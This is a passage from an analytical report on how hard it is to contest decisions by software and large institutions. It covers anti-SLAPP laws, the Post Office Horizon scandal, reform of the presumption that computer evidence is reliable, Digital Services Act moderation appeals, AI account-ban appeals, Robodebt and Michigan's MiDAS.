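Unlike a debt collector, who wants the money, some plaintiffs care less about winning than about what the lawsuit does to the defendant. A property developer who sues a local blogger for defamation may expect to lose but still consider the legal fees worth paying if the blogger stops writing. In terms of the settlement formula, such a plaintiff is paying to impose *c* on the defendant, so a stronger defence does little to discourage him.

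Such a case is called a SLAPP, or *strategic lawsuit against public participation*, a term usually credited to the sociologist Penelope Canan and the lawyer George Pring. More than 30 American states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant file a special motion requiring the plaintiff to produce evidence for the claim early in the case. The Institute for Free Speech's *2025 Anti-SLAPP Scorecard* compares this process to a mini-trial. Many of these laws also suspend discovery until the court rules on the motion and make a plaintiff who loses it pay the defendant's legal fees.

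In the earlier table, these laws move the defendant from the top left cell to the bottom right. Early dismissal makes the defence cheap. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, points out that fee-shifting also means a lawyer may take on a client who can't pay. But someone still has to file the motion. If a blogger would take a post down after the first letter, the law helps only if it deters the developer from sending one.

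Whether anti-SLAPP laws deter lawsuits is the hardest thing to measure, because court records don't include letters that were never sent or articles that were never published. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Who benefits from Texas anti-SLAPP law* found that individuals invoked the Texas law more than any other group. That answers the complaint that the law mainly serves media companies, but it doesn't show how many suits the law prevents.

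*When Speaking Freely Pays* (Guernsey, Serfling and Yan, 2026) uses the different dates on which states adopted these laws to estimate their effect on companies' cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand for holding the stock. The cost of equity fell, presumably because investors see less risk in a company whose critics can speak, since bad news comes out sooner. If so, the laws do change what people are willing to publish. But the link between a blogger's fear of publishing and a company's share price is indirect, and the study doesn't measure how many people the laws protect.

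The plaintiff's choice of court also limits the protection. The Media Law Resource Center's *Anti-SLAPP* (2025) reports that federal judges still disagree over which parts of a state's anti-SLAPP law apply in federal court. In 2024, one federal court in New York applied the fee provision of that state's law. A plaintiff who can sue in federal court has a reason to look for a court that won't apply such a provision.

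### The Post Office and its computer

The critic and the blogger at least know what they did and can explain it, but the people who ran Britain's local post offices could answer the claims against them only with evidence their opponent held.

From 1999 these sub-postmasters kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make it up, and in many cases prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people were wrongfully convicted between 1999 and 2015 because of the faulty software, according to Newswav's *Post Office campaigner Sir Alan Bates agrees multimillion-pound compensation deal*.

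These cases were much harder to defend because the courts presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, a rule set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Computer Weekly recounts that the courts fell back on this presumption after Parliament, on the Law Commission's advice, repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. That section had required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer had been working properly. According to the Expert Witness Institute, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the other side must then prove that it was not.

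A £20,000 shortfall in a branch account looks the same whether it came from theft, a typing mistake or a bug. To show that a bug was a real possibility, a sub-postmaster needed Fujitsu's error records and an expert who could interpret them. She had neither, and she could not ask a court to order the release of records she had never heard of. The new rule had replaced an automatic safeguard with an invoked one that only someone with inside knowledge of the system could use.

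The presumption was only one cause of the scandal. The Post Office also pursued people who insisted that Horizon was wrong, and it had far more money than any of them. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that it spent over £100 million of public money defending the system (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 people sued together in the High Court under a group litigation order, which lets a judge decide shared questions once for all the claims. Suing together helped because hundreds of unexplained shortfalls in unconnected branches suggested a problem with the Horizon software, even though any single shortfall might have suggested a careless or dishonest sub-postmaster. A commercial funder paid the costs, including those of experts, in return for a share of any winnings, and the claimants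 obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. The Post Office settled in December 2019, and days later the judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

The claimants kept about £11 million of the £57.75 million settlement after legal costs, the Law Gazette reports. That is roughly £20,000 each. Alan Bates, who led the action, told a committee of MPs that £46 million, about four-fifths of the settlement, was spent on bringing the case, according to an earlier Law Gazette article.

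The action cost about £83,000 per claimant. A sub-postmaster trying to prove the same thing alone would have faced a much larger bill, because examining the software costs about as much for one branch as for 555. Pooling made the case possible, but at first bringing it was not worthwhile for the claimants. The action's success made compensation schemes unavoidable, and victims who had stayed out of the action later received much higher offers from those schemes. The 555 were in the position of Shavell's first plaintiff in the pollution example. The government eventually made further payments to them.

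This victory applied only to Horizon. Some sub-postmasters were convicted on evidence from Capture, an earlier program. In March 2026 the first of their cases was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. The appellant had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

### Reforming the presumption

The Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption from January to April 2025 but had not changed the law by 10 March 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to abolish the presumption in criminal cases. The Conservative front bench agreed that it should go, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. She withdrew the amendment after the minister promised to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner,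 accepted this but said it left the presumption itself in place.

The main argument for keeping some form of presumption is that computers are everywhere. If prosecutors had to prove that every till, phone and breathalyser worked properly, trials would take longer and defendants could raise hopeless technical objections to cause delay. The ministry therefore wants any reform to cover software-generated evidence, including the output of AI and algorithms, and to exclude what a device merely records. Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India demand more proof than England does, and that their criminal courts still function.

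The withdrawn amendment, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Otherwise, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. This would not have restored the old automatic check, since a defendant would still have had to object, but she would no longer have needed to find the fault first. The change would have helped sub-postmasters who protested that Horizon was wrong, but done little for any who assumed, like the cleaner with the housing benefit, that they had made the mistake themselves.

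Shifting the burden matters even more for AI systems, because they can make mistakes without malfunctioning, so "operating correctly" is a poor test of their reliability. Suppose face-recognition software wrongly matches one innocent person in every thousand. If the police compare an image of a burglar with 50,000 photographs, they should expect about 50 false matches. A man wrongly matched in this way could search the software for years without finding a malfunction. He needs the error rate on images like the one in his case, which the police or the supplier may have but he does not. If the prosecution had to establish reliability, it would have to produce that figure or not use the match as evidence.

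American judges have considered a similar change, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. According to the National Law Review, it would require anyone relying on an AI system's output to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the facts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed the proposal on 7 May. Litigators say that judges already take AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, which gives supporters some reason for urgency.

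A new burden of proof would not by itself give defendants the means to test the other side's evidence. Baroness Kidron asked the Lords how anyone could contest an error "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, warned the ministry that reform would need to come with adequate resources for the people it affects. Even a high accuracy figure from a supplier is of little use to a defendant who can't pay an expert to examine how the supplier measured it.

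The British plan also concerns criminal trials. Arbuthnot asked whether the government would change the civil rules too. This matters because far more people will face a debt or overpayment calculated by software than will be prosecuted.

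## Appeals against platform moderation and AI account bans

The critic, the debtor and the sub-postmaster all had to spend money they might never recover to defend themselves. The European Union has tried to remove that cost for people when a platform takes down their post or account. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), in full force since February 2024, they can complain to the platform for free and then have an outside body review the decision for free or nearly so. Platforms now decide tens of millions of complaints every half-year, but only about 15,000 disputes reach the outside bodies, and a decision in the user's favour often changes nothing.

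### From a removed post to an outside review

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 of the Act requires it to send the user a *statement of reasons* that names the law or house rule behind the decision and explains how to contest it. Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. Under Article 21, the user can ask for a ruling from an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an independent organization certified by an EU country. The platform pays for this review, and the user pays a nominal fee at most. The user can also go to court. Someone who reports a harmful post can also complain and seek an outside ruling if the platform leaves the post up. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine certified bodies in eight countries.

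The appeal route sometimes works as intended. In December 2025 a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with both nipples blurred, as the site's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, found in the photographer's favour, and Facebook's owner, Meta, restored the picture in March, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026).

Users can hardly contest a moderation decision if the platform doesn't tell them which post allegedly broke which rule. Germany's regulator for the Digital Services Act received 3,321 complaints in 2025, up from 884 in 2024, when it accepted them for only part of the year. According to heise online's *DSA Report*, people objected mainly to poor explanations for suspended accounts and removed content.

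### How many decisions people contest

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. The Commission didn't say how many decisions platforms made over the same period, so these figures don't show what share of decisions users contested.

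The second half of 2025 is better documented because the largest platforms had to use a common reporting template for the first time. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals their reports. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed their original decisions in 39 per cent of them. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

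Counting the decisions themselves is harder, because the two official sources give different totals. Platforms send their statements of reasons to a public EU database and also publish totals in their own reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. The database held 169 million such decisions by TikTok, while TikTok's report counted 259 million. For users' content on YouTube, the database held 170,000 and YouTube's report counted 30 million.

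The table uses the platforms' own totals, in millions. The last column is an estimate of how many decisions were wrong, based on the *precision* each platform reports for its automated moderation, which is the share of flagged content that breaks the rules. TikTok's figure is 97.6 per cent, so if its other decisions are equally accurate, it got 2.4 per cent of all its decisions wrong, or 6.2 million.

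| Platform | Decisions | Complaints | Complaints as share of decisions | Reversals | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 | 15.4 | 6.0% | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 | 15.3 | 6.7% | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| YouTube, including adverts | 78.2 | 7.0 | 9.0% | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.2 |

On every platform except Snapchat, the usage rate is far above the 0.3 per cent for marketplace insurance denials, although a removed post usually matters less than a medical bill. People do seem to use complaint systems when complaining is easy. But the rates are rough, because some complaints come from people who wanted a post removed, and the decisions column doesn't count posts that platforms left up. Using the database's totals instead would raise TikTok's rate to 9 per cent and Snapchat's to 5 per cent.

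The last two columns are inconsistent for TikTok, which reversed more decisions than its reported precision implies it got wrong in total. Its software may be less precise than the company reports, or its reviewers may restore posts that did break the rules. Some reversals may also concern posts that TikTok had left up.

At YouTube, complaints corrected at most about one estimated error in nine, and at Snapchat about one in eighty. YouTube's precision figure is doubtful, because YouTube also reports that its software catches only 0.15 per cent of the user content that breaks its rules. But if the platforms' figures are even roughly right, YouTube had the highest usage rate of the four and still left most of its errors uncorrected. A high usage rate does little to correct errors if the users affected by them aren't the ones complaining, or if reviewers reject valid complaints.

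People also complain more when they have money at stake, as Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) illustrates for the first half of 2025. YouTube stopped or limited videos' earnings about 265,000 times. After complaints, it reversed 247,000 decisions of all kinds, most of them about earnings, so creators apparently overturned nearly half of the restrictions on their income. YouTube's other 52 million decisions drew at most 360,000 complaints, or 0.7 per cent. Google says that creators who earn money on YouTube have a quick, easy way to complain and are encouraged to use it.

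At the other extreme, Google Shopping merchants contested fewer than 0.07 per cent of the platform's 2.6 billion decisions, and Google overturned 71 per cent of those it reconsidered. More than nine in ten of the decisions concerned what Google calls data defects, most of which a merchant can presumably fix by correcting the listing. The low appeal rate is therefore less worrying than it looks, though the high reversal rate suggests that merchants leave some of Google's mistakes unchallenged.

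People who want a post taken down seem to have a harder time. For *Rights Without Reach* (2025), HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, reported content it considered illegal and then used the Act's remedies. Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, cites the results in a question to the Commission, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. HateAid won 24 per cent of its internal complaints in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025, and often waited more than 90 or even 180 days for a decision. After it had used every remedy, platforms had removed 57 per cent of the content. HateAid judged for itself what was illegal, so some of its complaints may have been weak. But most users know less about the law and would probably have done no better.

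### Rulings that platforms can ignore

In the second half of 2025, people took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that ended in a decision, 85.5 per cent went against the platform. Maynard leaves open whether this is because stronger cases reach this stage or because platforms review their own decisions too leniently. Platforms often lose by default because they send no evidence, which probably accounts for much of the rate.

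Platforms often do not send Appeals Centre Europe the content it needs to review a dispute. The Centre requests the content after checking that the dispute falls within its scope. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide in the user's favour by default. From April 2025 to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, and made nearly 10,300 decisions, 72 per cent of them by default. In the roughly 2,900 cases where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time.

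| What the user contested | Decisions | Made by default | Overturned when the Centre saw the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | over 3,200 | about a third | 63% |
| A post the platform removed | nearly 1,800 | about two-thirds | 52% |
| A suspended account | about 5,000 | nearly all | 35% |

The default rate follows from who holds the evidence. The Centre can view a post that is still online through the user's link, but once the platform has removed it, the Centre usually depends on the platform for a copy. To review a suspended account, it needs the last post that broke the rules, which the user may not be able to identify. The sub-postmasters had a similar problem with Fujitsu's error records, which a free procedure would not have solved either.

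Meta sent Appeals Centre Europe the disputed content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, or send only the text of the user's profile. Some platforms argue that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the material. Hughes runs the Centre, so this is one side's account, but the platforms' own explanations do little to contradict it.

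By August 2025 the Centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube because the company had sent it nothing, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. Another version of the same AFP story reports that YouTube strongly disputed the Centre's findings, saying the Centre had not reviewed all the flagged content, but the Centre could hardly review what YouTube had not sent. Privacy could be a good reason to withhold some material, since a suspended account may contain messages and personal details of people who have not agreed to let a third party read them. That reason is much weaker for a public video whose maker has asked the Centre to watch it. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has sent its first items, so whatever the obstacle was, it could be overcome. YouTube still maintains that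 comments are outside the Act.

A default decision does much less for a platform user than for a debt collector, who can use one to go after the debtor's wages. When a platform doesn't reply, the user gets a ruling that nobody can enforce, because Article 21 requires platforms only to engage with the dispute body in good faith. A platform that ignores a dispute still has to pay for the procedure. It may also attract regulators' attention, since the Act lists carrying out these rulings among the ways a very large platform can reduce the risks it creates.

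After a dispute body makes its recommendation, the outcome depends mostly on the platform. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, report how often platforms ended up treating content as User Rights recommended, including when it agreed with the platform. In 2025 the share was about 90 per cent at TikTok and 13 per cent at Meta. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok, 53 per cent against LinkedIn and less than 7 per cent against Meta. All three companies were subject to the same law, and the procedure was free to users.

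Many successful appeals were resolved before any ruling, because User Rights first shows the platform the user's explanation and invites it to reconsider. One platform corrected its decision at this stage in more than half of cases, while another did so in about 2 per cent. A dispute body without binding powers can still help users if the platform is willing to reconsider.

In the first half of 2025, outside bodies ruled at least partly against Google 66 times, and Google reports that it implemented none of those rulings. Google separately counts 169 disputes that ended without a ruling, some of which it may have settled. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, most of them about hate speech, and overturned the platform's decision in 68 per cent. It knows of only a handful that a platform carried out. After a Champions League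 match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, another group contested hundreds of racist posts on Instagram. By the time of its report, the Centre had ruled on 20 of them, all against Meta, and several of those posts were still online.

Platforms pay dispute bodies for their work, but users choose where to take a dispute, so a body that often finds for users may attract more business. This is a reason for caution about reversal rates, especially when they include default decisions. However, Appeals Centre Europe sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the account suspensions it could examine, which would be unlikely if it wanted only to please complainants.

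Many users also don't know that they can go to an outside body, and the Centre says platforms have made no progress in telling them clearly. Pinterest reported 184 million moderation decisions for the second half of 2025, yet the Centre received eight eligible disputes about Pinterest between September and the following March. Users who do go to an outside body often misunderstand which disputes it can handle. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and about half of the rejected cases fell outside Article 21.

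Awareness is growing, and the Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. But if platforms keep withholding content, more disputes will mostly produce more default decisions. The Centre also takes 65 days on average. That delay is tolerable for a family photograph, but even a successful dispute over a post about next week's election would come too late.

### Penalties for unfounded complaints

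People can abuse a free complaint process. An advertiser selling fake investments could automatically contest every removal at almost no cost, taking up time that reviewers need for honest complaints. Article 23 therefore requires platforms to stop processing complaints, for a limited time and after a warning, from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The largest platforms reported 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, including 1,516,915 by YouTube. They imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded reports of other people's content.

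The 1.5 million may be a count of appeals, although Maynard takes it to mean that platforms suspended more than a million people for filing junk appeals. In its report for the first half of 2025, Google stated that YouTube did not restrict users' ability to complain, and separately counted 114,362 suspended appeals about advertisements on YouTube. If YouTube put the same kind of count into the new template, the 1.5 million are appeals it declined to process, and a few persistent advertisers could have sent a large share of them.

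Complaints to YouTube, including those about adverts, rose from 2.2 million in the first half of 2025 to 7.0 million in the second, while reversals fell from about 870,000 to 670,000. Many more hopeless appeals would produce this pattern, but so would stricter reviewers or a change in what YouTube counts, since the reporting template was new. The 1.5 million suspended appeals can't by themselves explain the low success rate. Even if YouTube counted them all as failures, excluding them would raise the rate only from 10 to 12 per cent.

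The threat of suspension mainly affects users who complain often. A shop with 5,000 listings might complain often enough to risk suspension if faulty software keeps flagging the same harmless product, while a person who has lost one holiday photograph will not. For the shop, the loss from a failed complaint (*L* in the earlier formula) includes the chance of being unable to contest later mistakes, so it may choose not to contest doubtful cases.

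Google Shopping suspended 40,355 users from filing complaints in the first half of 2025, although it reversed most of the decisions that merchants contested. The suspended users' complaints may well have had no merit, but Google doesn't report how many of these users later received a wrong decision that they could not contest. The Act's annual independent audits might find such problems. KPMG compared the 2024–25 audit reports and found that Articles 20 and 23 were among those that drew the most negative opinions.

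Google Maps and Google Play limit abuse more gently. They accept only one complaint about each decision, so they don't need to suspend anyone. A user who argues her complaint badly can't try again, but she can still contest later decisions. An advertiser with thousands of accounts could still flood this system, so it may not suit YouTube. For ordinary users it seems the better rule, because it limits the work created by repeated complaints without making anyone afraid to file the first.

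### Banned AI accounts

Companies that sell access to AI models also ban users, and some let them appeal. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The table adds two earlier half-years from Anthropic's February 2025 and January 2026 updates.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Usage rate | Reversal rate |
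|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

According to Anthropic's help page, a banned user can appeal by logging in with the same account and filling in a form, though responses are taking longer than normal. Because appealing looks easy, an appeal rate of 3.5 per cent might suggest that nearly everyone else accepted the ban as fair.

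It might also mean that few of the banned accounts belonged to anyone who cared about them. A fraudster can open thousands of accounts with a program, and when the company closes them, opening more is easier than appealing. If 11 million of the 11.4 million were throwaway accounts, the owners of nearly all the other 400,000 would have appealed. If half were throwaways, only 7 per cent of real users appealed. Anthropic's published totals don't separate fraud from other violations, or paying customers from free accounts, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth.

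The trend is some evidence against the throwaway-account explanation. Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. If most of the added bans had hit accounts whose owners never appeal, the appeal rate should have fallen sharply, but it barely changed.

Google's figures also cast doubt on the assumption that owners of fraudulent accounts don't appeal. In the first half of 2025, Google closed 1.46 million accounts in the EU, cutting the users off from all its products, and gave spam as the reason for 98 per cent of the closures. It received 568,000 complaints in the category that covers these closures. The category also includes some complaints about advertisements, but Google received only about 5,000 reports that could have led to these. Only 24,000 closures were for reasons other than spam, far too few to account for all the complaints. Either many spammers do appeal, or Google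 closed many ordinary people's accounts as spam. Google reversed 7 per cent of the decisions it reviewed, which fits the first explanation better, unless its reviewers were too strict.

Google received about 39 complaints for every 100 account closures, compared with 3.5 for every 100 Anthropic bans. The value of the account may explain much of the difference. Someone who loses a Google account can lose years of email and photographs, whereas someone banned from Claude can switch to a competitor immediately. Anthropic also lets banned users export their data, with some restrictions, which gives them less reason to appeal. But for a business that has built its product on Claude, a ban can be as serious as losing a Google account.

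The rise in Anthropic's reversal rate on appeal from 3.3 to 10.6 per cent is harder to interpret. Detection software that bans eight times as many accounts may catch more innocent people, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. Anthropic reversed only 0.4 per cent of all bans in early 2026, so the true error rate could fall within almost as wide a range as in the insurance figures. If 1 per cent of the 11 million unappealed bans were mistakes, about 110,000 people wrongly lost their accounts and never appealed, more than twice as many as got their accounts back.

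Anthropic's Safeguards team builds the systems that detect violations and also investigates appeals. An EU user may have no outside body to appeal to, because Anthropic says only certain features of Claude.ai fall under the Digital Services Act.

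## Automated welfare decisions where appeal rights existed

People on benefits can't switch to another government the way someone banned from an AI service can usually switch to another service. During the 2010s, automated systems in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands helped officials demand money from people who owed less than claimed, or nothing at all. These people had a right of appeal, yet officials in all three places kept making the same mistakes on a large scale.

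### Robodebt

Australians on benefits who worked part-time or casually had to report their income every fortnight. From 2015 the government's Robodebt scheme compared their reports with what employers had told the tax office. The tax figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the software divided them evenly into fortnights, a method called *income averaging*. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six, correctly reporting no income. The software would spread her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and treat her as having A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits.

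The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, knew about this problem in advance. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to the *Summary of the report*, the Attorney-General's Department's digest of the Royal Commission's findings on Robodebt. That year, government lawyers also warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

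Before Robodebt, officials used matched tax data only to decide which cases to investigate. A compliance officer then reviewed the most suspicious files and often contacted the employer, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the president of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch. If she didn't reply, or her explanation didn't satisfy the department, it recorded a debt and added a 10 per cent "recovery fee". As with the presumption that Horizon was working properly, the government had replaced a safeguard that applied automatically with one that people had to invoke themselves.

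The evidence was often hard to find. The scheme went back to 2010–11, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so a recipient might need payslips from a casual job she had left six years earlier. The department admitted that 60 per cent of the people it targeted refused to deal with it or dropped out partway, The New Daily (2019) reported. It collected from many of them anyway, by cutting their benefits or taking their tax refunds. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement.

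Recipients could appeal free of charge to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018) cites official figures showing that 450 people appealed between July 2016 and March 2018. In that period, the tribunal cancelled or changed the debt in 151 (36 per cent) of the 416 cases it decided.

SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reports the department's reply that the debts set aside made up less than 0.1 per cent of reviews that had ended in a debt. Since the tribunal had set aside 141 debts, there must have been more than 141,000 such reviews, and at most about three people in a thousand had appealed. The department was treating the low rate of appeals as evidence that the debts were accurate. It also pointed out that appellants could bring fresh evidence, which might explain why they won. That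 is a fair point about many appeals, but here the fresh evidence was often what a compliance officer would once have collected before anyone recorded a debt.

### Why individual wins did not spread

Tribunal members questioned the legal basis of the averaging method in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114, according to Kyrou. That many losses on the same point would normally force an organization to change its practice, but the tribunal's structure let the department keep using the method.

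The tribunal held first appeals in private, with only the recipient present, and did not publish the decisions. It usually published decisions from its second tier, but a case reached that tier only if one side appealed the first result. Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal again. The department had a reason but never appealed any of these rulings, so they stayed private.

The most important ruling came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. Carney had ordered the department to address questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It left two questions unanswered and did not attend. Carney then held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes, on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. In later cases,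 it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling. In May 2018 the department received internal advice against appealing another decision, because an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

The department could lose strong cases without anyone outside finding out, so it did not have to pay to keep them out of court, as Galanter's car manufacturers did. The New Daily (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, the head of the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission she had never read Carney's ruling, and that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That explanation is weak, because by May 2017 Bundy had sent the department's chief lawyer a summary of cases that mentioned the ruling.

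The Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate government departments without waiting for an appeal, but this safeguard failed too. When the Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017, officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. They then sent it with a false explanation that the scheme had changed to deal with the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman relied on their assurance that Robodebt was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

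### The test cases and the settlements

Two court cases led the government to end the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, represented two recipients, Masterton, who applied to the Federal Court in February 2019, and Amato, who applied in June. Days after Masterton's application, the department recalculated her debt, and the Royal Commission found that the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. But the litigation forced the government to ask its lawyers whether it could win. In March they advised that Masterton had good prospects, and in September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The minister announced on 19 November that the government would stop raising debts on that basis, nearly eight months after the first advice. The scheme closed in June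 2020.

The government expected Robodebt to save A$4.8 billion. By the Royal Commission's count, it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up. In the earlier formula, *u* was tiny and the department ignored the cases it lost, so errors cost it almost nothing. That changed when *K*, the cost of a single defeat, suddenly covered the whole scheme.

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to repay the debts. Wilkie (2020), an Australian MP, said that the repayments excluded people who had appealed, and that many of them had received unfair results. If he was right, people who appealed would have been better off paying without objecting.

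A class action brought a further A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared whether it was. Two class members cited these documents in seeking to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus costs. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

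People who had repaid money under an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment that may bring much more. Unlike in 2021, they had to register first, and about 34 per cent did. Any compensation left over returns to the government. Beach did not treat the registration rate as a sign of either approval or discontent. The settlement was widely publicised, but many members of the class plausibly "struggle to deal with any kind of bureaucracy". According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the administrator expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin the individual ones in mid-2028.

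### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan began checking unemployment claims with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was used to accuse people of fraud as well as to demand money. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software looked for discrepancies, sometimes by spreading an employer's quarterly figures evenly over the weeks. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If she did not answer within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. She then had 30 days to appeal.

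Many people did not know they had anything to answer. When MiDAS went online, it searched six years of old claims, according to Michigan Public (2017). It therefore sent questions to people who had long since found work and had no reason to check an old account with the unemployment agency. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. A lawyer for some of the accused told Michigan Public that clients had lost their homes or pleaded guilty to crimes they had not committed.

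The auditor found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. The agency stopped issuing automated findings in August 2015, after a trade union and several claimants sued in federal court.

The state then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, which few decision-makers ever do. WKAR (2017) reported that the state checked more than 62,000 of these findings and reversed about 44,000, or roughly 70 per cent. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), an earlier state review of a smaller group had found 93 per cent wrong. The two reviews covered different cases, and the larger one is more useful here because it shows what happened to people who never appealed.

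With these results, it is possible to compare reversal rates with checks that did not depend on anyone appealing.

| Decisions | Overturned on appeal | Result of a separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2019 | over 80% | 13% wrong |
| MiDAS fraud findings | 92% | about 70% of unappealed findings reversed |
| Robodebt debts | 36% | 95% of averaged debts differed from a manual calculation |

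The reversal rate was far above the error rate in the first row, somewhat above it in the second and far below it in the third. The Robodebt comparison is the roughest, because some of the averaged debts may have been wrong by only a few dollars and the tribunal also heard appeals about debts that did not involve averaging. But the department used averaging in 52 to 66 per cent of debts between 2017 and 2020, so a 36 per cent reversal rate almost certainly understated the error rate.

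Compensation took much longer than the review. Claimants sued the state in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* in 2015. The state resisted until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could recover damages, and then agreed to pay $20 million. A court approved the settlement in January 2024 for a class of about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Many others who had received refunds were excluded because the settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money after a certain date (Michigan Public, 2022). The cutoff came from a Michigan rule that gives people six months to notify the state of a claim, so some of those who had missed the deadline to appeal missed this one as well.

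### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

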